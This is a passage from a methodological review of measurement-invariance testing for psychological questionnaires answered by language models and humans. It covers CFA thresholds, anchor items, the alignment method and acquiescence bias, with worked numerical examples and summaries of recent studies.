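| Questionnaire | 5% critical value | Increase in χ², equal loadings | Increase in χ², equal intercepts | CFI, configural | CFI, scalar |
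|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: noticing climate change | 19.7 | 16.1 | 219.4 | .827 | .640 |
| Study 2: computing skills | 30.1 | 36.9 | 272.6 | .954 | .932 |
| Study 3: shame and guilt about using AI | 12.6 | 3.6 | 6.9 | .993 | .994 |
| Study 4: anxiety about AI | 15.5 | 12.7 | 19.1 | .972 | .967 |

Only Study 3 passes every test. Study 4 passes by the CFI rule, but requiring equal intercepts makes its fit significantly worse when the difference is tested by plain subtraction. Study 1's factor model fits poorly even before loadings or intercepts are held equal, and it fits much worse with equal intercepts.

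Studies 3 and 4 also had an advantage over Studies 1 and 2, which used existing questionnaires. The researchers chose the items for Studies 3 and 4 by running an exploratory factor analysis on GPT-4o-mini's answers, then ran the gender test on the same simulated data. This selection had already removed items that did not suit the model's way of answering, so the results are probably better than one could expect from a published personality questionnaire.

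### Human answers against simulated ones

Cipriani and colleagues also compared the simulated answers with those of about 300 real people per study. The table shows the CFI of each model.

| | Configural | Metric | Scalar | Strict | Levels that the researchers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | .894 | .853 | .762 | .000 | None |
| Study 2 | .953 | .937 | .906 | .819 | Configural, and partly metric |
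| Study 3 | .980 | .972 | .961 | .000 | Configural, metric and scalar |
| Study 4 | .962 | .956 | .949 | .390 | Configural, metric and scalar |

The abstract describes "consistent configural and metric invariance" between real and simulated data, but the paper's table of results shows configural invariance in three of the four studies and full metric invariance in only two. Those two used questionnaires built from simulated answers. In Study 2, the researchers counted metric invariance as partly supported because the rise in RMSEA (0.012) was within the limit but the fall in CFI (0.016) was not.

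Even the tests that were counted as successes are borderline. In Study 3, requiring equal intercepts lowered CFI by 0.011, slightly more than the limit, and the researchers accepted this as approximate invariance. In Studies 3 and 4, the metric and scalar steps each raised χ² by between 25 and 45, on six or eight degrees of freedom, so a chi-square test would probably reject invariance at all four steps.

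The researchers suggest that questionnaires developed on simulated answers may carry over better to people because language models read items in a more standard way, less influenced by individual circumstances. That is possible, but these questionnaires were also the shortest, with 9 and 13 items, and the factor analysis had selected items that belonged together. Selecting items the same way from human answers, then testing the resulting questionnaire on a language model, would help separate these explanations.

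Strict invariance failed in every study, which is unsurprising given the averaging. If a single answer from GPT-4o-mini had been exactly as noisy as a human answer, with independent noise for each prompt, averaging over three prompts would have reduced its noise variance to a third of the human variance. The strict test would have failed for that reason alone. Comparing residual variances therefore requires the same number of answers per item from both groups. This also applies to comparisons between languages.

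### Thresholds for five-point answers

Averaging three answers on a six-point scale gives 16 possible values, so a linear model is a reasonable approximation. A single answer on a five-point scale has only five possible values, and a linear model can miss changes in how respondents use them.

The threshold model assumes a continuous response behind each answer:

x* = λη + ε

The respondent chooses option 1 if x* is below the first threshold, option 2 if it lies between the first and second, and so on. Five options need four thresholds. At trait level η, the probability of choosing an option above k is

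Φ((λη − τₖ) / √θ)

where τₖ is now the threshold between options k and k + 1, θ is the residual variance, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Scalar invariance requires all four thresholds of each item to be equal in both languages.

For example, suppose x* has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in both languages, but the outer thresholds are further out in Chinese.

| | Thresholds | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Variance |
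|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | 6.7% | 24.2% | 38.3% | 24.2% | 6.7% | 3.0 | 1.02 |
| Chinese | −2.0, −0.5, 0.5, 2.0 | 2.3% | 28.6% | 38.3% | 28.6% | 2.3% | 3.0 | 0.75 |

The item's mean is the same in both languages, so a linear test of equal intercepts detects no difference. If every item changes in this way, the linear model can fit the smaller variances as smaller differences between personas in Chinese, and all its tests may pass. The threshold model can detect the change because only the outer thresholds have moved. If all four had moved outwards in proportion, the threshold model couldn't distinguish this from a smaller spread in x* either.

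With 12 five-point items, holding the thresholds equal adds 48 constraints. In a common version of the model, these constraints also let the analyst estimate 13 more parameters, namely the Chinese latent mean and the spread of each item's x* in Chinese. The step therefore gains 35 degrees of freedom instead of 11.

The usual estimator for this model is WLSMV, a form of weighted least squares. It uses the counts of each answer to estimate the thresholds and the correlations between the continuous responses, then fits the factor model to these estimates. Maximum likelihood can also fit the threshold model, but it becomes slow with many factors. Robust maximum likelihood on the raw numbers is a reasonable alternative when the answers are spread fairly evenly over five or more options. Language models' answers are often less evenly spread, and a model may choose 4 for nearly every persona, so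 WLSMV is usually the better default for single answers.

WLSMV also requires a special difference test, because simply subtracting the two models' χ² values can be badly wrong. *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* (Zheng, 2026) used WLSMV to compare Black and White Americans' answers to four questions about the qualities children should have, a common measure of authoritarianism. When the model for a 2008 election survey also required equal latent means, χ² rose from 414.17 to 460.40. Subtraction gives 46.23, but the reported test statistic is 22.70.

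In all four surveys that Zheng analysed, equal loadings were acceptable but equal thresholds were not. In the 2016 election survey, for example, equal loadings raised chi-square by 7.0 on seven degrees of freedom, while equal thresholds raised it by 15.5 on three. The questions were about equally sensitive to authoritarianism in both groups, but people from different groups with the same level of authoritarianism tended to choose different answers. The surveys did not include language models, but a translated questionnaire could easily show the same pattern, and a researcher who stopped after testing equal loadings would miss it.

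Zheng's paper gives inconsistent requirements for comparing latent means when some items differ. It first requires at least one item with equal loadings and equal thresholds, but elsewhere claims that equal loadings are enough, even if the thresholds of the anchor items vary freely. The stricter requirement is right for ordinary comparisons, because if every threshold can differ, the analyst can raise the latent mean and move the thresholds to compensate. As with intercepts, the data then cannot determine either.

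### Options that a model never uses

If no persona chooses option 1 in Chinese, the software may stop running or drop the lowest Chinese threshold. Either way, the researcher can't test whether that threshold equals the English one. Merging options in both languages, the remedy mentioned earlier, discards information. An item reduced to two options has only one threshold, so the researcher can't use it to tell whether the spread of x* has changed.

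An option may go unused in one language even if the item works the same way in both. With the English thresholds above, 6.7% of personas choose option 1. If the thresholds are the same in Chinese but a higher trait level raises the average x* by one standard deviation, only about 0.6% will choose it. In a sample of 200 personas, there is then a 29% chance that none will choose it.

A Bayesian version of the model can keep all five options by using a prior for where the thresholds lie. The estimate of the missing threshold then comes mostly from the prior, so the researcher should try more than one prior. Whichever approach is used, it is worth repeating the analysis with the options merged differently. A difference in latent means that appears under only one way of merging depends too much on that choice to be reported as a change in the trait.

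### Item networks instead of factors

Zhang and Ma avoided intercepts and thresholds. Their digital twins gave less varied answers than the people they imitated, which Zhang and Ma argue makes intercepts and residual variances differ even when the items have not meaningfully changed.

The argument depends on what causes the compression. If the twins differ less in the trait, multigroup CFA can represent this with a smaller latent variance, and the intercepts can remain equal. But if a model moves every answer halfway towards 3, items with intercepts of 2 and 4 then have intercepts of 2.5 and 3.5, and no change in the latent mean can explain why one rose and the other fell. The scalar test would correctly fail, because respondents with the same trait level now give different answers.

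In a network analysis, each item is a point, and a link between two items represents their correlation after controlling for all the other items. A penalty removes the weakest links. A community is a group of items linked more strongly to one another than to the rest, and it takes the place of a factor. An item's network loading is the sum of the absolute strengths of its links within its community.

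Configural invariance here means that the same communities of items appear in both groups. Zhang and Ma resampled the data many times, removed items that landed in their usual community less than 70% of the time, and repeated the process until the communities were stable. To test whether the loadings were equal, they repeatedly shuffled the labels "human" and "twin" and checked whether the loadings differed more under the real labels than under the shuffled ones. The method has no equivalent of an intercept, so it can't establish the scalar invariance needed to compare means.

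Study 3a used the 44-item Big Five Inventory and data from 2,058 Americans. Four language models answered as each person's twin at seven levels of persona detail, which gave 28 comparisons with the human answers. The five expected communities appeared without removing any items in 15 of them: all seven for Gemma-4-31B-it, four for gpt-oss-120b, three for DeepSeek V4-Flash and one for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Another 12 reached what Zhang and Ma call partial configural invariance, mostly after they removed unstable or misplaced items, and the remaining comparison failed.

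These partial successes can have drawbacks. When Qwen's personas contained only demographic details, the removed items included every reverse-keyed agreeableness and conscientiousness item. The remaining items fitted the expected structure, but those two scales no longer controlled for a general change in readiness to agree. The resampling also pooled the human and twin answers, so finding a stable structure is weaker evidence than finding one in each group separately.

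None of these comparisons reached metric invariance. When Gemma's personas contained only demographic details, for example, 27 of the 44 network loadings differed significantly from the human ones, and 18 of those were stronger in the twins. The largest difference was 0.33, on a reverse-keyed openness item about preferring routine work.

The number of significant differences may overstate how many items changed, because an item's network loading also depends on its neighbours. If four items measure one trait, each with a standardised factor loading of 0.7, then each has a network loading of 0.74 without the penalty. If the factor loading of one item rises to 0.9, the network loadings of the other three fall to 0.65, although those items have not changed. With enough respondents, a network test could flag all four items, whereas a test on factor loadings could identify the one that changed.

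In Study 3b, which used a different 60-item inventory and 702 people, fewer than half of the loadings differed significantly. However, the smaller sample made differences harder to detect, and most comparisons again required removing items (14 in one case), so this may not be a better result. Even the human answers did not form five clean communities on this inventory.

### One model at different levels of persona detail

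Zhang and Ma also compared each model with itself across the seven levels of persona detail. These ranged from demographics alone to demographics plus all the other psychological measures and the person's answers in a set of decision-making experiments. This comparison comes closest to testing invariance across persona prompts, because the model and the questionnaire stay the same while the description of the person changes.

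When Zhang and Ma combined all seven levels of detail, the items of the 44-item inventory still formed the five expected communities for Gemma, DeepSeek and Qwen, and nearly every item was in its usual community in every resample. For gpt-oss-120b, three items about art split off from openness to form a sixth community. The grouping of items was therefore quite robust to the amount of detail, at least in the combined data.

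The loadings were less robust. On the 60-item inventory, they differed mainly in comparisons involving the least informative personas, such as those with only demographic details, and less between personas with similar amounts of information. A prompt that gives only age, gender and region may lead a model to fill in the rest from a stereotype, which could make answers to some items correlate more strongly than they would with a fuller description.

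Less detailed personas also changed the communities in some comparisons between models. Zhang and Ma combined the four models' answers to the 44-item inventory. When the personas contained only answers to the decision-making experiments, the reverse-keyed conscientiousness items formed their own community. With the fullest personas, they were in the same community as the other conscientiousness items.

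All seven levels described the same people, so their answers were paired, but the shuffling treats them as if they came from unrelated respondents. This probably makes the test less sensitive, much as ignoring pairing does when comparing means. Comparing a model's average agreeableness with a short persona to its average with a long one would also require equal intercepts, which these comparisons don't establish. Until somebody tests for equal intercepts, researchers who compare languages or families of personas should give every persona about the same amount and kind of information, so that a difference in detail isn't mistaken for a difference between the groups.

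## Finding the items that changed and estimating the remaining difference

A failed scalar test, like the one for GPT-4o-mini's male and female personas, shows that some item intercepts differ between the groups, but not which ones or how many. It also doesn't estimate the difference in latent means. The researcher therefore looks for the items responsible, lets their parameters differ between groups, and estimates the latent difference from the remaining items. The resulting model has partial invariance.

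### Freeing one item at a time

The search for changed items starts with the residuals of the scalar model, which are the gaps between the actual and predicted item means. In case B, where only item 4 had changed, the gap was 0.6 for item 4 and 0.2 for each of the others. Most software also reports a modification index for each constraint, which is roughly how much chi-square would fall if the researcher freed that constraint. A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

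Suppose case B has 300 separate respondents per language and every item has a residual variance of 0.6. Freeing the intercept of item 4 then lowers chi-square by roughly 100. Freeing the intercept of item 1, 2 or 3 instead lowers it by roughly 10, which is also significant, because item 4 has raised the estimated latent mean, which no longer fits the sound items. A researcher who freed every significant item at once would free all four and have no items left for comparing the languages. It is better to free only the item with the largest modification index, refit the model and check the indices again. In case B, freeing item 4 removes all the misfit. If an item's loading differs, the researcher should free its intercept too, because the size of an intercept difference has no fixed meaning when the loadings differ.

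This search can go wrong when several items have changed in the same direction. If items 3 and 4 are both 0.8 higher, equal intercepts give a latent difference of 0.4, and all four items are 0.4 away from their predicted values. The modification indices are then equal apart from noise. If item 4 has the largest index, the search frees items 4 and 3 and ends with a latent difference of 0. If item 1 has the largest index, the search frees items 1 and 2 and ends with a latent difference of 0.8. *What cultural values determine student self-efficacy?*, a study of 42 countries and economies, warns that this kind of exploratory search may make more errors as the number of items grows.

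Noise can also make an unchanged item look changed. With 12 unchanged items and independent tests at the 5% level, there is a 46% chance that at least one will be significant. Raising the modification index cutoff to about 8.2 lowers that chance to 5%. The researcher should also confirm the result on respondents not used in the search, keeping each persona's English and Chinese answers in the same half of the data. This is easy with language models, because the researcher can write a second set of personas instead of splitting the first. Rerunning the original personas is a weaker check, because it repeats any peculiarities of those personas.

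*The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (2020) gives an example from a questionnaire about how threatening AI seems in different areas of use. One item about AI making decisions had a different intercept when the questions concerned loans. After the researchers let that intercept differ, holding the others equal raised chi-square by 21.3 on 14 degrees of freedom (p = 0.094), and they accepted partial scalar invariance. They had identified the item from the same answers, so a new sample would have given a stricter test.

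### How the choice of anchor changes the result

An anchor item is one the researcher assumes works identically in every group. In case B, the estimated latent difference depends entirely on which items serve as anchors.

| Intercepts held equal | Latent difference | Apparent changes in the other intercepts |
|---|---|---|
| All four items | 0.2 | None allowed, so the model fits badly |
| Items 1 to 3 | 0 | Item 4 is 0.8 higher |
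| Item 4 only | 0.8 | Items 1 to 3 are each 0.8 lower |

With item 4 as the anchor, a translation error appears as a trait shift of 0.8, and the three unbiased items look biased. The last two models fit equally well, so choosing between them requires assuming that most items, or the chosen anchors, have not changed. The researcher can't confirm that assumption from these answers and needs other evidence, such as the translators' notes on which statements have close equivalents in both languages.

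Ideally, the researcher names several anchors before seeing the answers. With a single anchor, the researcher can estimate a latent mean but has no constraint on the intercepts to test. Repeating the analysis with each item as the only anchor also helps. In case B, three of the four items give a latent difference of 0, so the 0.8 from item 4 looks suspicious.

An anchor also has to measure the trait reasonably well. With a single anchor, the estimated latent difference is the difference between the item's means in the two groups, divided by its loading. If a translation raises the item's mean by 0.05, the error in the latent difference is 0.05 when the loading is 1 but 0.5 when the loading is 0.1.

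Zheng shows that sound anchors can work well. In a simulation with 1,000 respondents, two groups differed by 0.2 on the latent trait, and four of the eight items had thresholds that differed between the groups by up to 0.5. With the other four items as anchors, the model estimated a difference close to 0.2 in nearly all conditions, while the error in the average scores grew with the threshold differences. However, the averages used only the four shifted items, and the anchors were sound by design. In the real surveys, the anchors for authoritarianism were questions on other subjects, such as optimism and feelings towards ethnic groups. Such questions may carry little information about authoritarianism. The anchors also failed the test of equal thresholds in three of the four surveys.

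Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, ran an anchored test on the answers of just over 100 language models to two translated benchmarks, MGSM (mathematics problems) and Global MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects). The anchors were the quarter of items whose difficulty ranks varied least across languages. Averaged over languages, 48.3% of the tested MGSM items and 31.8% of the tested MMLU items functioned differently from English. For those items, the chance of a correct answer changed by roughly 38 percentage points for a model whose ability matched the item's difficulty. If the untested anchors are counted as unchanged, the shares are about 36% and 24% of all items. These results are only indirect evidence about value items. A model may miss a mathematics problem in Swahili because it understands Swahili poorly, but it may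 fully understand a portrait of somebody who values obedience in both languages and still respond differently, since the portrait has no correct answer. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and larger ones may have less trouble with translated questions.

### The alignment method

Alignment removes the need to name anchors. Asparouhov and Muthén (2014) introduced it in *Multiple-Group Factor Analysis Alignment* for comparing many groups, where a manual search becomes impractical. Eight languages give 28 pairs to compare for each item, and Muthén and Asparouhov (2014) point out in *IRT studies of many groups* that 50 countries give 1,225.

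The method starts from the configural model, in which every group has a latent mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Let λ₀ and τ₀ be a group's loading and intercept for one item in that model. If the group instead has a latent mean κ and variance ψ, the same answers imply

λ = λ₀ / √ψ

τ = τ₀ − κλ₀ / √ψ

Every choice of κ and ψ fits the data exactly as well as the configural model. Alignment chooses the values that make the loadings and intercepts as similar as possible across groups. For each item and each pair of groups, it applies a loss function f to the difference in loadings and to the difference in intercepts, then adds up the results, giving larger groups more weight. The loss function is

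f(x) = (x² + ε)^(1/4)

where ε is a small number such as 0.0001 that makes the calculation more stable. For all but tiny differences, f(x) is close to the square root of the size of x.

In case B the loadings are equal, so only the intercepts matter. The table ignores ε and adds a squared loss for comparison.

| Latent difference | Intercept differences, items 1 to 4 | Square-root loss | Squared loss |
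|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| 0.2 | −0.2, −0.2, −0.2, 0.6 | 2.12 | 0.48 |
| 0.8 | −0.8, −0.8, −0.8, 0 | 2.68 | 1.92 |

Alignment therefore gives a latent difference of 0 and attributes the whole change to item 4. The square root rises steeply near zero and then flattens, so four differences of 0.2 add 1.79 to the loss, while a single difference of 0.8 adds only 0.89. A squared loss penalises the single large difference more heavily and gives a latent difference of 0.2, the same value as forcing all the intercepts to be equal.

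### When alignment gives the wrong answer

If items 2, 3 and 4 all rise by 0.8, the loss is 2.68 at a latent difference of 0 and 0.89 at a latent difference of 0.8. The alignment estimate is then a trait shift of 0.8, and item 1 is flagged even though it is the only item that has not changed. Muthén and Asparouhov warn about the same problem when most items shift by the same amount. If only items 3 and 4 rise by 0.8, the loss is 1.79 at both values, and which one is chosen depends on noise.

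Alignment handles changes in different directions better. If item 3 falls by 0.4 while item 4 rises by 0.8, the loss at 0 is 1.53, lower than at any other value, even though half the items have changed. Asparouhov and Muthén (2022), in *Multiple Group Alignment for Exploratory and Structural Equation Models*, suggest as a rule of thumb that fewer than 20% of the loadings and intercepts should differ, but also report simulations in which the method worked when half of them did. They argue that the percentage matters less than whether the true parameters are also the simplest description of the data. Unrelated translation errors will probably scatter in both directions. A tendency to give more socially desirable answers in one language would push most items the same way, which is much harder for alignment to handle. If every item shifts together, as in case C, alignment attributes the whole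 shift to the trait.

Alignment requires most of the differences between pairs of groups to be close to zero, as *Accounting for Measurement Bias* (2025) notes. Adding languages can make this requirement harder to meet. If a random 10% of items have changed in each of two languages, about 19% of items will differ between them.

Muthén and Asparouhov recommend a simulation when more than about 25% of the parameters differ between groups. Their example used 17 civic knowledge questions that students in 14 countries answered in two surveys ten years apart. After alignment, 33% of the thresholds and 11% of the loadings still differed significantly in some group. When they simulated data from these estimates, alignment recovered the factor means accurately. The simulation is a good check on whether the sample is large enough, but it assumes the aligned solution is correct, so it can't show that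 alignment picked the right items.

Results just above and just below these percentage limits are similar in quality. *Bullying in Elementary Schools* compared countries in the Persian Gulf and found that 42 of 198 parameters (21.2%) differed. Because this was over the 20% limit, the researchers switched to another version of alignment, which reduced the number to 36 (18.2%). A difference of six parameters is a weak reason to trust one result and reject the other.

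### Trust in scientists in 68 countries

In *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness*, Yang and Ma (2026) used alignment to reanalyse a survey of 69,534 people in 68 countries and regions. Twelve items measured scientists' perceived competence, integrity, benevolence and openness. Constraining the loadings to be equal lowered CFI by only 0.006, but constraining the intercepts as well lowered it by another 0.029. A partial invariance model did not converge.

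Yang and Ma then aligned each factor separately. They accepted a solution if fewer than 20% of the parameters differed and the alignment R² was above 0.90. Alignment R² is the share of the cross-group variation in an item's loadings or intercepts that differences in latent means and variances can explain.

| Factor | Intercepts that differed | R², loadings | R², intercepts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
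| Benevolence | 9.8% | 0.981 | 0.999 | Accepted |
| Openness | 7.4% | 0.986 | 0.999 | Accepted |
| Competence | 9.8% | Far below 0 | Far below 0 | Rejected |
| Integrity | 11.3% | Far below 0 | Far below 0 | Rejected |

The two diagnostics gave conflicting results for competence and integrity, with few parameters differing but enormous negative R² values. The calculation had probably failed, because the common loadings for both factors were 0.000 even though the items' average loadings were around 0.6. Without survey weights, competence passed easily. The weights had a large effect in Albania, where the CFI of the factor model was 0.591 with them and 0.898 without. Integrity failed in all six versions of the analysis, so there is more reason to doubt it.

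R² can mislead in less extreme cases too. If two languages have almost the same latent mean, there is little variation to explain, and R² can be low even though the items have barely changed. Asparouhov and Muthén warn that R² values are often hard to interpret. Yang and Ma also replaced the usual loss with a squared one, because the usual loss can bias R². But a squared loss spreads a change over all the items instead of isolating it, as case B shows.

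After alignment, 62 of the 68 countries changed rank, by a median of three places, but most of this change came from leaving competence and integrity out of the aligned score. Dropping those two factors from the original score, without alignment, also changed the rank of 62 countries. When Yang and Ma compared aligned and unaligned scores for the two remaining factors, 36 countries changed rank, with a median change of one place. Anybody who aligns a model's scores across languages should compare aligned and unaligned scores on the same items.

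The usual standard errors for alignment also don't account for the pairing of answers when the same personas respond in every language. Resampling by persona, keeping each persona's answers in all languages together, would give more suitable standard errors.

### Many small differences

Alignment suits a questionnaire in which a few items have changed a lot. If nearly every item has changed slightly, Bayesian approximate invariance is a better choice. The researcher lets every intercept differ between languages but gives the differences a prior with a mean of 0 and a small standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 0.1, for example, the prior puts about 95% of the differences within 0.2 of 0.

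This works well when the small differences roughly cancel. If four items with loadings of 1 shift by 0.10, −0.10, 0.05 and −0.05, the estimated latent difference stays at 0. But in case B, such a prior acts much like a squared loss and gives a latent difference close to 0.2 in a large sample. The estimated change in item 4 is then 0.6, which is six prior standard deviations from zero, so the researcher should free that item and refit the model.

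### How many scale points a change costs

A significance test doesn't show whether a changed item matters for the result. For that, the researcher can calculate how far the expected answer differs between languages at the same trait level η:

(τ₂ − τ₁) + (λ₂ − λ₁)η

Averaging this over all the items gives the effect on the scale score. In case B, the shift in item 4 raises the answer to that item by 0.8 points and the score on a four-item scale by 0.2, but it would raise the score on a 12-item scale by only 0.07. A distortion of 0.07 would account for little of an observed difference of 0.5 between languages, but most of a difference of 0.1.

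Changes in loadings need a second measure because positive and negative effects can cancel. Suppose an item's loading drops from 1.0 to 0.5 while its intercept stays the same, and the personas have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.6 on the trait. The item's average answer doesn't change, but agreeable characters get lower scores and disagreeable ones get higher scores, typically by about 0.3 points. The dMACS index, which Christopher Nye and Fritz Drasgow proposed in 2011, avoids this cancellation by taking the root mean square of the difference in expected scores over the trait distribution and dividing it by the item's standard deviation.

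These effect sizes also depend on the anchors. With items 1 to 3 as anchors, all of the 0.2 difference in case B comes from item 4 and none from the trait. With item 4 as the anchor, the other items contribute −0.6 and the trait contributes 0.8. A report should therefore give the effect sizes for each defensible set of anchors.

### How often human questionnaires fail

Marsh (2016) says in *What to do when scalar invariance fails* that invariance tests usually fail when researchers compare many groups. *What cultural values determine student self-efficacy?* likewise describes scalar invariance as rare in large cross-national comparisons.

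Some well-known surveys fail at earlier stages of invariance testing. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) cites a 2016 study by Alemán and Woods, which found that value scales from the World Values Survey lacked configural and metric invariance outside advanced post-industrial democracies. There is evidence of metric invariance for the short version of the PVQ in the European Social Survey, but metric invariance doesn't permit comparisons of means.

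A failed scalar test between a model's English and Chinese answers is therefore not evidence that models are unusually inconsistent. However, similar failures in human surveys do not make the model's failure acceptable, because those surveys often cover dozens of countries, which gives the items many more chances to differ than two languages do. The human failures also matter for studies that compare models with national averages from the World Values Survey, because those averages may not be comparable with one another.

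### Whether invariance is necessary

Since so many established questionnaires fail invariance tests, some researchers doubt that comparisons need invariance at all. The political scientist Christian Welzel and three co-authors argued in 2021 that non-invariance is an overstated problem. They claimed that much of it is an arithmetic effect of scales with fixed ends. When a country's average is close to the top of the scale, its answers have less room to vary, so the items correlate more weakly even if everybody understands them the same way.

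With the English thresholds from the earlier example, raising the average underlying response by 1.5 standard deviations lowers the variance of the answers from 1.02 to 0.63 and the item's linear loading by about a quarter, even though the thresholds stay the same. Language models often give most personas an answer near one end of the scale, so this effect could easily make metric invariance appear to fail when it holds.

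Bart Meuleman and co-authors replied that factor models for ordered categories already deal with this problem. They also challenged the alternative preferred by Welzel and his co-authors, checking whether national averages correlate as expected with other national characteristics. Such correlations are hard to interpret unless the averages are already comparable. As Yang and Ma summarise the reply, non-invariance can distort means, rankings and associations in ways that look like real differences between groups. The dispute has since spread to cross-cultural psychology, where Kusano and colleagues questioned the usual requirements in 2025 and Sterner and Goretzko defended the importance of invariance in 2026.

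Alexander Robitzsch and Oliver Lüdtke raised a different objection in 2023, arguing that valid comparisons do not require full, partial or even approximate invariance. Freeing an item removes its influence on the estimated difference, but the item may behave differently for reasons that are part of the trait being measured. The mean of item 4 in case B could have risen because of a mild translation. But the model might also portray people as more helpful in the second language without making them more agreeable in other ways, and freeing the item would then discard a real finding. The item means would be the same either way, so the researcher has to decide based on the item's wording and what they want to measure.

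This objection is a good reason not to free items automatically, but invariance testing is still needed. The argument from correlations is weaker for language models than for countries. With 60 countries, a researcher can check whether the averages follow other national characteristics, whereas comparing English and Chinese answers yields only one difference. A researcher can report a difference in average answers without an invariance test, but attributing it to greater agreeableness requires defending an assumption about which items stayed the same.

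## Separating a trait shift from a change in response style

In case C, every item became easier to agree with in the second language, but the answers still passed the scalar test. *Does Acquiescence Disagree with Measurement Invariance Testing?* (2023) reproduced this problem with simulated respondents. Two groups had the same average trait, but one also tended to agree with items regardless of their content. When all the items were forward-keyed, the answers passed every step of the invariance test, but the estimated latent means differed by 0.19 standard deviations when the tendency to agree was moderate and by 0.35 when it was strong.

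### What reverse-keyed items reveal

As shown earlier, answers to reverse-keyed items, before flipping, help distinguish a change in the trait from a change in the readiness to agree. Both can also change at once. If the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items both average 3 in English, the possible results are as follows.

| Change in the second language | Forward mean | Reverse mean, unflipped |
|---|---|---|
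| The trait rises by 0.2 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Readiness to agree rises by 0.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Both rise by 0.2 | 3.4 | 3.0 |

Let m be the midpoint of the scale, t the respondent's distance from it on the trait, and b the response bias, meaning a pull towards one end of the scale whatever the item says. The expected forward mean F and reverse mean R are

F = m + t + b

R = m − t + b

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes b, and adding them removes t. This gives one estimate from half the difference and another from half the sum:

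t = (F − R) / 2

b = (F + R) / 2 − m

Suppose a model's forward and reverse means are 3.4 and 2.6 in English but 3.5 and 2.9 in Chinese. The trait estimate falls from 0.4 to 0.3, while the bias estimate rises from 0 to 0.2. A researcher who used only the forward-keyed items would report that the trait rose by 0.1.

Real items also differ in how easy they are to agree with. This distorts the estimates within one language, but the distortion cancels out when comparing two languages if each item is equally easy in both. If a translation makes the forward-keyed items 0.2 easier and doesn't change the reverse-keyed items, the trait and bias estimates both rise by 0.1. Researchers therefore still need to search for changed items.

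### Response bias in 56 models

Jelena Meyer, David Garcia and Dirk Wulff applied this method in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*. They gave the IPIP-NEO-300, a 300-item Big Five questionnaire, to 46 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and ten proprietary models, including versions of GPT-5.4 and Claude. Each model counted as one respondent and answered without a persona, one item per request, at temperature zero. They compared the models' answers with existing answers from 20,993 people.

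They then correlated forward means with reverse means across respondents. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with high forward means have low reverse means, so the correlation is negative. If they differ mainly in response bias, it is positive. When the trait and the bias are independent and each mean covers enough items for noise to be negligible, the correlation is

ρ = (σ_b² − σ_t²) / (σ_b² + σ_t²)

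where σ_b² and σ_t² are the variances of the bias and the trait. Rearranging gives the share of the variance that comes from bias, which is (1 + ρ) / 2.

| Trait | All 56 models | 51 models whose answers varied | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +.73 | +.63 | −.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +.64 | +.57 | −.74 |
| Extraversion | +.81 | +.74 | −.75 |
| Agreeableness | +.61 | +.55 | −.69 |
| Neuroticism | +.68 | +.59 | −.82 |

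Response bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the variance between models, compared with 9% to 16% between people. Five models showed extreme bias, giving the same answer to all 300 items. Without them, the same formula gives about 78% to 87%, so they do not explain the result.

The bias pushed some models towards the upper, agreeing end of the scale and others towards the lower end. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) likewise reports that some current models strongly favour "yes" and others "no". Meyer and colleagues therefore doubt that the cause is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, since it should push most models towards agreement.

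Larger open models were only slightly less biased. The correlation between the size of the bias and the logarithm of the parameter count ranged from −0.14 to −0.25 across the five traits, none of them significant. With 46 models, a correlation must reach about 0.29 in absolute size to be significant at the 5% level, so the study could easily have missed a modest improvement. Proprietary models were less biased than open ones, and the difference was significant for agreeableness and neuroticism. Their typical bias matched the human median for agreeableness and conscientiousness but was roughly twice the human median for openness and extraversion. The study included only ten proprietary models, which is too few for firm conclusions about such models in general.

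Bias also made questionnaires look reliable. Meyer and colleagues added 24 measures of risk-taking, including self-report scales and gambling tasks, to the five personality scales. Across these 29 instruments, those with a higher proportion of reverse-keyed items tended to have a lower average correlation between items. The strength of this relationship was −0.95 for models and −0.41 for people. Cronbach's alpha for the models ranged from 0.85 to 0.96 on instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, while the average correlation between items was close to zero on balanced instruments. The pattern held for all ten ways they prompted the models, including reversing the answer options.

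A researcher can therefore change a model's profile by choosing different items. Suppose a model has no leaning on extraversion but a bias of 0.5 points toward agreement on a five-point scale. It scores 3.5 on the forward-keyed items and, after reverse-scoring, 2.5 on the reverse-keyed ones, so it can look sociable or reserved depending on the items used. Meyer and colleagues compared profiles based only on forward-keyed items with profiles based only on reverse-keyed items. The two differed for every model, but the average difference was about half as large for proprietary models as for open ones.

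### What the shares do and do not imply

These percentages describe differences between models and can't be carried over to languages or personas. Each percentage depends on how much the respondents differ in the trait, and the 56 models all scored close to the midpoint. For example, if the bias variance is 0.16 and the trait variance is 0.04, bias accounts for 80% of the total. If a model plays personas with a trait variance of 0.36 and the bias variance stays the same, bias's share drops to 31%.

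A large bias may be harmless in a comparison between languages. If a model's answers are 0.3 too high in both Chinese and English, the bias cancels when the researcher subtracts one score from the other. The bias distorts the comparison only if it differs between the languages.

*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) provides some indirect evidence that response style can change with language. Braun had five models classify legal texts, either by choosing between two labels, such as "valid" and "void", or by answering yes or no. In English, the yes/no format increased the number of negative answers for all five models, by between 31% and 203%. Most of the models also answered "no" more often when asked whether they disagreed, so the bias was toward the word "no" rather than toward disagreement. German and Polish showed no consistent pattern. For GPT-4o, the yes/no format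 increased negative answers by 70% in English and 21% in Polish but reduced them by 24% in German. The difference may come from the tasks, because each language had its own. Classifying a contract clause is also very different from rating a statement about oneself.

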